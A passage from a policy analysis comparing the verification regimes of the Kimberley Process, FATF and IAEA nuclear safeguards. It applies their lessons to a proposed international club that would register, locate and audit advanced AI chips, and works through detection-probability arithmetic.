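FATF is tougher than the Kimberley Process but not fast. Assessors visited Monaco in February and March 2022, and their report appeared in January 2023, according to FATF's *Monaco*. FATF added Monaco to its grey list in 2024 and removed it more than four and a half years after the assessors' visit.

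### Are the reviews selective, or an exercise in box-ticking?

Critics say FATF lists countries without powerful allies. None of the 65 jurisdictions it put on its grey list or blacklist between 2010 and 2020 belonged to the G7, and only two, Argentina and Turkey, belonged to the G20. In early 2025, more than half of the grey-listed countries were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025).

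Poor countries may have weaker controls. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reported that, according to FATF's president, Giles Thomson, assessors had rated 84% of the outcomes they examined in the least developed countries as low. But those ratings come from the system the critics distrust, so they can't show whether the critics are right. The listing of Monaco, Bulgaria and Croatia in 2023 and 2024 is better evidence that richer countries can be listed too, though none of the three is a great power.

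FATF has responded by changing whom it reviews first. Since October 2024 it has given priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. It spares the least developed countries unless members agree that they pose a significant risk. FATF (2024) expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list in the next cycle. The threshold is still selective, but because it is published, outsiders can see who benefits. The harder test is whether peers will give a large power bad ratings. In October 2026 the plenary adopted an evaluation of the United States, which is due to be published in December.

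The more serious worry for anyone who wants to copy the method is that a country could tick the boxes without reducing money laundering. Much of the evidence consists of laws, statistics and case studies supplied by the country, and assessors don't trace dirty money through its banks. A government could open dozens of small investigations to satisfy its action plan and leave well-connected launderers alone. allAfrica's summary of Côte d'Ivoire's reforms lists activities of this kind, such as more prosecutions and better access to company records, but doesn't cover whether less money was laundered.

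FATF's effectiveness ratings assess whether a country's measures work in practice, and Monaco's case suggests that better laws alone don't get a country off the list. In December 2024 FATF announced that Monaco had made progress on its laws and had new ratings on 15 Recommendations, but Monaco stayed on the list for another 22 months. This is somewhat reassuring, though a government that prepared its witnesses well could probably still get through a two-day visit without changing much.

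### What nuclear inspectors measure

Nuclear material is easier for inspectors to check than diamonds or money. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Each state declares what material it has, where it keeps it and how its facilities work, and reports changes as they happen.

The basic check compares how much nuclear material a plant should have with how much inspectors find. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 50 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 88 kg, the operator has to explain the 2 kg unaccounted for. The plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, someone may have measured badly, or someone may have taken it.

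Whether the missing 2 kg matters depends on how much material a bomb takes. The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The missing 2 kg would be a quarter of a significant quantity of plutonium. But if a large plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors couldn't rule out a theft large enough for a bomb from the sum alone.

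On their visits, IAEA inspectors count and weigh items, compare the results with the operator's books, and send samples to laboratories. Once they have measured a container, they attach a seal that will show whether anyone has opened it, and cameras record the room while they are away. If the seal is intact and the footage has no gaps, they don't have to measure everything again. Exporting governments seal Kimberley parcels themselves, whereas an IAEA seal belongs to the inspectors and protects a measurement that they have made or checked.

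Inspectors must also find a loss early enough for other countries to react, which is called *timely detection*. The IAEA's glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, says that detection time should roughly match conversion time. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components if it had already built and tested everything else it needed.

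The IAEA's own goals don't quite meet this standard. It estimates that a state could convert plutonium metal in seven to ten days, but its usual goal for detecting the loss of separated plutonium is one month. For plutonium still inside spent fuel, which a state would first have to extract, the estimate is one to three months and the goal is three months. The glossary also allows longer detection times in a state where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity, so a mistake in that conclusion would also slow the routine checks.

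### North Korea's plutonium, 1992

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The next month its government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor, in a single experiment in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped laboratory surfaces for traces.

A laboratory can work out when plutonium was chemically separated from the amount of americium-241 in a sample. Reactor plutonium includes the isotope plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. The samples from Yongbyon indicated separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also didn't match the plutonium it was supposed to have come from.

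This is much stronger than any evidence the Kimberley Process has had about a parcel's origin. The inspectors could show that the declaration was false without needing a defector, a campaign group or a confession. But they couldn't show how much plutonium was missing. It might have been a few grams or enough for a bomb.

To find out, they needed to examine waste at two undeclared sites that US satellite photographs had helped to identify. The North Korean government called them military sites and refused access. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, a visit outside the usual programme, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states that can decide by majority vote, declared North Korea non-compliant and reported it to the UN Security Council.

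In May 1993 the Council then passed a resolution that asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. China, which could have vetoed anything stronger, abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and a deal with the United States froze the Yongbyon reactor from 1994 to 2002. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb and more than thirteen years after the referral. The Kimberley Process removed the Republic of the Congo in five weeks, with far cruder evidence.

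### More access, but not everywhere

North Korea's undeclared sites, and a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, showed that inspectors were poor at finding undeclared material, though they were good at checking what states had declared. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA approved in 1997, was the main remedy. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of certain equipment. It must also allow *complementary access*, which lets inspectors visit places beyond the usual measuring points to look for undeclared activity or resolve an inconsistency. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working.

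Complementary access would have made it harder for North Korea to justify keeping inspectors out of Yongbyon's waste sites, but it wouldn't have forced the country to let them in. No state has to adopt the Additional Protocol, and a government that has adopted it can still turn inspectors away and accept the diplomatic consequences. States can also object to individual inspectors.

Nuclear safeguards are also lighter for powerful states. For 2024, the IAEA's conclusions about the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty covered only "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Its conclusions about India, Israel and Pakistan covered only the particular items and facilities under safeguards. FATF, despite complaints that it is selective, does evaluate the United States and China by the same Recommendations as everyone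 else.

### What makes a consequence credible

| | Kimberley Process | FATF | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Host must agree to each visit or mission | Evaluation comes with membership; staying out or blocking publication can trigger review | Treaty requires inspections; Additional Protocol needs separate consent |
| Frequency | At most five years apart on paper, thirteen in Liberia's case | Six-year cycle, with follow-up after three years or sooner | Depends on the material; one-month detection goal for separated plutonium |
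| Independent measurement | Very little, apart from special cases | Little; assessors test the country's evidence against outside sources | Inspectors weigh, sample, seal and film |
| Publication | Full reports usually closed | Full report with ratings | General yearly conclusions; detailed reports go to governments |
| Decision rule | Consensus to exclude | Ratings trigger review; consensus to name a country or release it | Board majority can refer; permanent Security Council members can veto sanctions |

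FATF and the Kimberley Process both send small teams of officials from other governments, depend heavily on what the host chooses to show them, and decide by consensus. So peer review can't be the whole reason the Kimberley Process struggles to act. FATF's peers know that their ratings will be public and that certain ratings lead to a review. A government that wants to protect a friend in FATF has to argue for a better rating in front of assessors who have written down their reasons, while in the Kimberley Process it only has to withhold its agreement at the end.

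But FATF's members may accept these rules because the penalty is mild. A grey-listed country keeps its seat and its banks keep operating, whereas a country excluded from the Kimberley Process loses its legal market. Governments might well refuse to let a set of ratings trigger something that severe. FATF uses its harshest measures much more sparingly. In November 2026 its blacklist contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, all already isolated, and it was calling for countermeasures against the first two. FATF had expressed "significant concern" about Vietnam, a much more important trading country, and given it until February 2027 to show improvement.

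The IAEA is stronger than FATF at establishing facts and weaker at imposing consequences. Its inspectors can use measurements to settle a factual dispute that FATF's assessors could only argue about, and its Board can declare a violation over a member's objection. But the consequences then depend on the Security Council, where any permanent member can block them. In 1993, better measurements would have shown the Council how much plutonium was missing, but they wouldn't have changed China's vote. Sanctions agreed in advance might have done more, if the permanent members had ever been willing to commit to them.

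## What a certified-compute club could check

A certified-compute club would need to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are, who uses them and what they compute. Its inspectors could count chips, much as nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, whereas Kimberley teams can't count or weigh the diamonds in a riverbed. But a count wouldn't show who uses the chips, because someone on another continent can rent a chip's computing power without touching the chip. In late 2026, the methods for counting and locating chips were much further along than the methods for finding out who used them and for what.

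### Two proposals

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new International AI Agency would set safeguards for the most advanced AI systems and judge whether each country's regulation met them. Members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to countries that passed. The agency would begin by checking published documents, then add remote monitoring, and eventually visit the largest data centres. A country that failed would keep its existing chips but lose access to new ones until it complied. Belfield expects this to hurt because chips become outdated within years or even months, so a government can't rely on a stockpile for long.

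*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying jurisdictions rather than firms. A state would qualify by adopting international standards and showing that it could enforce them. Its own regulator would inspect companies, and the international body would inspect them only if the government asked. Members would refuse products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

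In one version of the plan, a state would have to write these trade bans into its own law to be certified. Trager and colleagues argue that enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to organise to avoid it. The Kimberley Process's similar ban on trade with non-Participants did not apply to Venezuela while it remained a Participant. Such a ban can work only after someone has decided which states are outside the club, and the proposal leaves open whether the governing board would decide this by consensus, by weighted votes or in some other way.

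Belfield draws on nuclear treaties and export controls, and Trager and colleagues draw on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. Neither proposal is modeled on the Kimberley Process, but the certification plan is closer to it in practice because each government would inspect its own companies. There is a good reason for this, since foreign inspectors inside a leading AI firm might learn how to build its models or leak that knowledge. But the club would then depend heavily on what governments reported about themselves.

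The United States already grants conditional access to chips without a club. In November 2025, its Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). One government set the terms for two companies, so nobody else had to agree.

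### A batch of 10,000 chips

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes 10,000 advanced chips for an American designer, which sells them in servers to a cloud company in Malaysia.

| Step | Who supplies the evidence | What could contradict it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory output | Manufacturer and designer | Packaging firms' records, designer's sales and stocks | Commercial records exist; sharing them with a club is proposed |
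| Unique identity | Designer | Inspection of the chip, cryptographic test | Deployed on newer Nvidia chips |
| Registry | Manufacturers, sellers and resellers | Factory totals, audits | Proposed |
| Transfer report | Seller | Buyer's report, customs records | Partly deployed under US export rules; full chain of custody proposed |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Site visit, electricity use | Nvidia checks customer sites; Malaysia plans compulsory disclosure |
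| Random audit | Club's inspectors | A second inspection, the operator's records | Proposed |
| Location verification | Chip and operator's server | Site visit, response time measured from outside | Software deployed; compulsory hardware features proposed |
| Retirement | Owner | Witnessed destruction, later activity by the same chip | Proposed |

Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The number of chips TSMC made for Nvidia should equal the number Nvidia sold, scrapped or kept. This is a mirror comparison with better data, because one company is paying the other for the goods. A designer that wanted to hide 1,000 chips would need its manufacturer to falsify records too. If a tenth of a batch of 10,000 failed testing, someone would also have to confirm that the 1,000 chips recorded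 as scrap really were scrap.

US rules already put some responsibility on factories. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), manufacturers and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips if their designer lacks US approval. A rule that took effect on 19 November narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption.

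The chips then need identities that stay with them after resale. Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support cryptographic attestation, a test to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia's monitoring service offers this test for those two generations but not for the older Hopper chips, which include the widely used H100.

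The seller of the servers would report the transfer to the registry. Under Belfield's chain of custody, the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip, which would give each reseller a reason to check the next buyer. But someone still has to see the chips, because a seller and a fictitious buyer could file matching reports, just as two Kimberley members can agree on the weight of a parcel with a false origin.

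The operator's electricity use offers a rough check. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs (the processors most used for AI), according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip drew about a kilowatt, including cooling, the batch of 10,000 would need 10 megawatts. The operator would have to explain why a supposedly busy site drew only four. But 200 missing chips would change the total by only 2%, and extra cooling in a hot week could hide that.

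Random audits could find smaller losses. If 500 of the 10,000 chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see 60 chips picked at random from the registry would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gone. If only ten were missing, the chance would be about 6%. Small thefts could add up across many sites, but inspectors who audited 100 such sites would almost certainly find a missing chip somewhere, though they might mistake it for a clerical error.

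Nvidia does its own checks at customers' sites after delivery, but it profits from selling to those customers. A club could use Nvidia's findings, but would need its own inspectors to choose which sites and chips to check.

At the end of a chip's life, its owner reports that it has been destroyed. A remote check may not be able to confirm this, because a smuggled chip may also fail to respond. An inspector would have to watch the destruction or match the remains to the registry.

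### Finding a chip by the speed of its reply

In the best-developed method for locating a chip remotely, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server.

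If a server in Europe contacted a chip diverted to China, 8,000 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 53 milliseconds. The extra delay compared with a chip in Europe would therefore be much larger, and easier to measure, than the few microseconds Belfield gives.

A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could be due to either distance or a congested network. The club would therefore need trusted servers fairly close to the data centres. Even then, it would be hard to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait. The method also works only if nobody has extracted the chip's secret key.

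Nvidia has deployed a version of this. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the system uses data from the servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. An open-source program on the operator's machines collects the data and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs.

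*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. By comparison, the United States approved up to 70,000 chips for G42 and Humain alone. Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement and didn't explain how it would verify locations during an audit.

### Objections to tracking

Eastland recalls in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's own announcement has greatly weakened the feasibility objection. But a system that works for cooperative customers might fail with an operator that wants to cheat, and the number of chips it covers is a poor measure of how much smuggling it would catch.

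Privacy is a more lasting concern. A supplier could use data from a server to learn how busy a customer's machines are, and perhaps something about the customer's business. A location check needs only the chip's identity, its signed reply and the time the reply took, so a club could forbid the collection of anything else. That limit wouldn't fully resolve the concern for Fleet Intelligence, which also monitors the health of the machines.

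The security objection depends on what else the club builds into the chip. Belfield lists location verification alongside remote enforcement, in which a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving signed permission. A government would have good reason to fear running hospitals or banks on chips that a foreign state, or possibly someone who stole the signing keys, could switch off. But a chip can report its location without having an off switch, so the club could require location verification and ban remote enforcement. A smuggled chip would then keep working, but that seems worth accepting, at least at first, because governments are much more likely to agree to a location check than to remote enforcement.

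Inspections of data centres raise fears about trade secrets, just as inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention did in the 1990s, when the American drug industry lobbied against them. To address this, Belfield proposes visiting only the largest clusters and examining randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, without looking at what customers are running.

Honest customers may also face delays. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers there who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He worried that the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval for chips. A club would rely on companies responding this way, though this is only one company's view.

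The more serious problem for a club is that Nvidia is collecting evidence about its own customers. In March 2026 two senators disputed its claim that it hadn't known about chips diverted to China in a scandal involving Super Micro, an American server maker. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that Nvidia denied any awareness or involvement. Other governments shouldn't have to decide whether to believe the company. A club could run its own location servers, which would be cheap compared with the chips.

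### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon make some tracking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. By 11 November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final defence bill. Eastland reported that the bill's text was due within days. As of 4 December the act wasn't law because Congress still had to pass the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

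According to Eastland, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The reliability of the data the law produces would depend largely on how the department interprets "inventory monitoring". Letting a data centre comply by counting its own chips would produce another self-reported statistic, but if the chips had to respond to an outside server, the result would be a measurement that the owner couldn't simply make up.

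### Who is using the chips?

A Chinese company that can't legally import the chips could still rent them over the internet, even if all 10,000 are in Malaysia, auditors find them every time, and each one responds to its location check on time. A chip reports the same identity and location whether a Malaysian hospital is using it or a Chinese firm is training a model on it.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued its November rule to close this gap. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that are linked and share work. A data centre that starts serving such customers after the chips arrive needs permission then. Centres that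 were already serving them must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 750 H100s. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second. A customer who achieved 40% of that speed would need about 39 days for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, which Trager and colleagues gave in 2023 as an example of a size at which governments might require a licence. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Belfield says governments had begun to apply additional scrutiny, would take more than ten years. The rule should therefore make it hard to train the largest models at a single site, while allowing a good deal of smaller work.

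Evidence about users comes mainly from the data centres. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects exporters to obtain records of a centre's customer checks, including checks on whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own its customers. If the centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign. Company registers, bank records and whistleblowers could contradict a false customer file that a location check couldn't detect.

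The club would therefore rely on cloud companies' own records, much as the Kimberley Process relies on diamond buyers to record their purchases and sales. Cloud companies are larger and keep better electronic records than most buyers in a mining town, but they may still not know who ultimately controls a customer, especially one that rents through an intermediary. A customer could also divide its work among unrelated providers. Trager and colleagues propose making each data centre report customers that train advanced models, so that a regulator can combine the reports.

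### What are the chips computing?

Knowing the customer's name doesn't settle this either. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. A regulator would need to know whether a customer was running one of these or training a general-purpose model on the same chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for restricted companies. So a company that isn't restricted might need a licence because of where its finished model will go.

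Belfield suggests that auditors could send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that was busy with an unreported training run might not answer in time. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the work, which protects the customer. So a late answer would justify questions but wouldn't prove that anyone was training a forbidden model.

Trager and colleagues go further and would have companies describe a large project in advance, including its training methods, data and hardware, and give regulators technical means to confirm that it ran on the declared chips. Both ideas were still proposals in late 2026. A club could require the declarations now and punish false ones, but it would have to detect them mostly through interviews, contracts, internal records and leaks.

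### Older chips and undeclared data centres

A registry that opened in 2027 would start without entries for the large number of advanced chips already sold, some of which have passed through several owners. The club could ask each government for an opening declaration and then audit it, but would have no earlier registry to compare it with. Factory and sales records would give an approximate total.

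The gap should shrink as new chips are sold. If the amount of computing power sold doubled every year, everything sold before the registry opened would equal sales in the registry's first year. After three years it would make up only an eighth of the total, even if every old chip still worked. Better algorithms would keep old chips important for longer by letting people do more with them, and Belfield concedes that export restrictions encourage research into such algorithms.

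Undeclared data centres are easier to find when they are large. Belfield expects the largest training clusters of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. A government can't easily hide such a cluster's power lines and cooling equipment from satellites. But 750 chips, enough to reach the US limit on remote access, might need less than a megawatt, and many ordinary factories use more than that.

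Inspectors would have a much stronger case for a visit if the registry showed that chips were missing and a satellite photograph showed a suspicious building. This evidence would not establish that the missing chips were inside, and inspectors would still need permission to enter, as the IAEA did in North Korea.

### How many chips do smugglers divert?

In 2024 Belfield wrote that most assessments found diversion to be relatively small. Cases revealed since then suggest the problem may be larger, but they don't show how much has been diverted in total.

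In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to China. In November 2025 it had indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments through countries including Thailand and Malaysia. These are allegations, and prosecutors may have valued whole servers rather than the chips alone. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million. Those transactions would total at least $800 million, or about 20,000 chips at an assumed price of $40,000 each. The article doesn't say what period the count covers or how it was made.

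All these numbers come from adding up known or suspected cases. They suggest a minimum if the allegations are true, but they leave out networks that nobody has found. They also can't show whether smuggling is rising, because adding investigators would raise the count even if smuggling stayed the same.

With a registry, inspectors could use a much better method, random sampling. Suppose the registry listed a million chips in a region, and inspectors looked for 1,500 of them, chosen at random. If they found 96%, they could estimate that 30,000 to 50,000 of the million were missing. Some of those would be broken or wrongly recorded, so the inspectors would need to investigate before concluding that chips had been smuggled. This method was impossible for diamonds in the Central African Republic, because nobody had a list of the stones that miners had found.

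Insiders could help explain the gaps. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, but the House had not yet approved it when the article appeared. The act would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that resulted from their information and bar employers from retaliating. Farai Maguwu's arrest in Zimbabwe showed that protection matters as much as the reward, and an American law may not offer much protection to a warehouse worker in Malaysia.

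### Chips compared with diamonds

Chips are far easier than diamonds to monitor at the source. No government could have counted what each digger found at Marange, but many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Belfield places the critical firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Even the nuclear industry is less concentrated, with between six and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use equipment that the main nuclear export group controls.

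A club could also check only a small share of chips, whereas the Kimberley Process has to cover every rough diamond. According to Belfield, state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Diamonds lose their paper trail when a dealer mixes parcels, but a chip with a secure identity can be traced through any number of resales.

The advantage is smaller once the chips are in use. A smuggler has to move a diamond to profit from it, and a customs officer has some chance of finding it on the way. A data centre can sell computing to a forbidden customer without moving the chips. Chips are hardest to monitor after they are installed, unlike diamonds, which are hardest to monitor at the mine.

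Concentrated production would also change who ran the club. The few governments that control the supply could cut off a buyer without asking 60 others. Belfield acknowledges that countries might see this as an unfair divide between those allowed a powerful technology and those denied it. He names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as importers that might resent the limits. The club would still need importers to cooperate, because auditors would need access to their data centres and customer records.

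The count at the source would cover only chips made by the club's own suppliers. If a Chinese factory sold advanced chips to an excluded country, those chips would never enter the registry. In 2024 Belfield thought that countries without access to the leading chips were years, if not decades, from making equivalents. The club's chip count would become less complete as those countries caught up.

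## How strong monitoring must be before a member is excluded

Even with a complete count of chips, the members of a certified-compute club would still have to decide when to exclude one of their own. An exclusion is credible if the accused state expects the other members to find and punish a real violation, and if those members have good reason to believe the accusation. Chayes (2021), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, gives arms control two similar tasks, deterring would-be violators and reassuring states that comply.

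In Guinea, the Kimberley Process lacked the evidence to make an accusation. It had the evidence in Zimbabwe, but the consensus rule blocked suspension. The arithmetic below shows how much difference stronger monitoring could have made in each case. The probabilities and payoffs are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones for diamonds or chips.

### Finding a significant violation in time

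American arms negotiators accepted that some violations might go undetected. According to Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was confident it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch lesser violations that called for a political response. Woolf finds the two standards quite similar in practice. Paul Nitze, defending the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, promised the Senate "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union couldn't deploy a meaningful force undetected.

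This standard suited missiles because a hidden missile loses much of its value. In a speech reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a few. But it couldn't test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he told senators that a secret force would become steadily less reliable.

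Smuggled diamonds and chips keep much of their value. A dealer can sell a hidden diamond at once, and a chip in an unmarked building can train a model as well as one in a declared data centre. A club therefore has less time to act than it would if hidden goods were harder to use or sell, and must decide in advance how large a violation must be to matter.

A sensible measure for chip monitoring is how long the missing hardware would need to train a forbidden model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Governments would update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days. But the 750 or so H100s allowed under the US limit on remote access could finish such a run in about 39 days, so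 a cheat could complete two between updates. Catching a violation in time would therefore depend mostly on the draft's other measures, which are 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips and challenge inspections when a violation is suspected.

### What random inspections can find

Suppose a country declares 100 mines or data centres, five of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that they miss the first bad site is 80/100. If they miss it, the chance that they also miss the next is 79/99, then 78/98, 77/97 and 76/96. Multiplying the five fractions gives a 32% chance that they miss all five, and so a 68% chance that they select at least one.

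In general, if k of N declared sites are in breach and inspectors choose n, the chance of selecting at least one is:

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N.

Inspectors would have to visit 45 sites to raise the chance to 95%. They could also return to inspect a second random sample of 20, which would bring the total chance to 90% if the same five sites were still in breach. A club that inspected a new sample every six months would reach 90% within a year, but with visits five years apart, the second sample would come far too late to matter.

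Inspectors also have to recognise a breach when they see one. If they did so at only 60% of the bad sites they visited, the 68% would fall to 48%. If the government leaves a site off its list, inspectors have no chance of drawing it, however many declared sites they visit.

### How far to trust an alarm

Suppose 5% of members commit a serious violation in a given year, and monitoring flags 60% of violators but also 5% of honest members. In 1,000 annual reviews, 50 would involve a violator, and 30 of those would produce an alarm. The other 950 reviews would produce about 48 false alarms. Only 39% of alarms would therefore be correct, so members could reasonably doubt them.

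If monitoring detected 90% of violators and raised false alarms about only 1% of honest members, 83% of alarms would be correct. Most of the gain comes from avoiding false alarms. Raising only detection, to 90%, would bring the share of correct alarms to 49%, while cutting only false alarms, to 1%, would bring it to 76%. A club that wants members to believe its accusations should probably spend money on checking doubtful figures before spending more to find others.

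Members may also disagree because they started with different expectations, as O'Neill (1991) points out in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*. Under the weaker system, with 60% detection and 5% false alarms, a rival who thought there was a 20% chance that the accused was cheating should raise that estimate to 75% after an alarm. A friend who began at 1% should raise it only to 11%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same alarm, so a club has to gather enough evidence to persuade the friend.

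O'Neill also shows that better monitoring can leave members less certain that an alarm is correct. Governments that know monitoring has improved will cheat less often, so an alarm is more likely to be false. If the better system, with its 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, reduced the share of violators from 5% to 1%, an alarm would be right only 48% of the time. The system would still be a success, because there would be far fewer violations.

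Whether an alarm convinces members also depends on who raises it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, some of which concluded that they couldn't trust American evidence. If a member believed that an accuser would accuse 40% of its innocent rivals, an accusation should raise that member's estimate of the chance that the accused is guilty only from 5% to 7%. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish anyone.

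How sure the members should be of a violation before they act depends on what they plan to do. If wrongly excluding an honest member does nine times as much harm as letting a violator stay, they should exclude a member only when they are more than 90% sure. An unnecessary inspection does much less harm. If it did half as much harm as missing a violation, being about 33% sure would be enough, so even the weak alarm would justify sending a team.

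### Two warnings from one set of books

Two weak alarms can be strong evidence if they are independent. If two checks each detect 60% of violators and wrongly flag 5% of honest members, both will flag a given violator 36% of the time and a given honest member only 0.25% of the time. A member flagged by both is therefore a violator 88% of the time, which makes a double alarm more reliable than a single alarm from the much stronger system.

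A ministry's annual report and its statistics are not independent, because the same officials probably compiled both from the same records. A clerk's wrong total can therefore set off a false alarm in both. Suppose an honest member with one false alarm has a 50% chance of a second. A double alarm would then be right only 43% of the time, hardly better than a single one.

Two reassuring documents can also be misleading, because officials who hide smuggled diamonds in the production figures will also leave them out of the annual report. The exact match between Sierra Leone's production and export figures is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

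Campaign groups and foreign governments can also repeat each other without realising it. If two organisations interview the same smuggler, their reports rely on a single witness. An importing country's customs records, a mining company's audited accounts and a geological survey are more useful together because different people produced them, with different reasons to make mistakes.

### When cheating stops paying

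Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. Woolf writes that many American analysts opposed treaties with the Soviet Union during the 1970s and 1980s because they expected their own government to detect violations and then do nothing.

Let G be what a government gains from a violation and L what it loses if the members exclude it. They detect the violation with probability p, and once they have detected it, they exclude the violator with probability q. A government that weighs only these costs and gains will comply if:

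pqL > G

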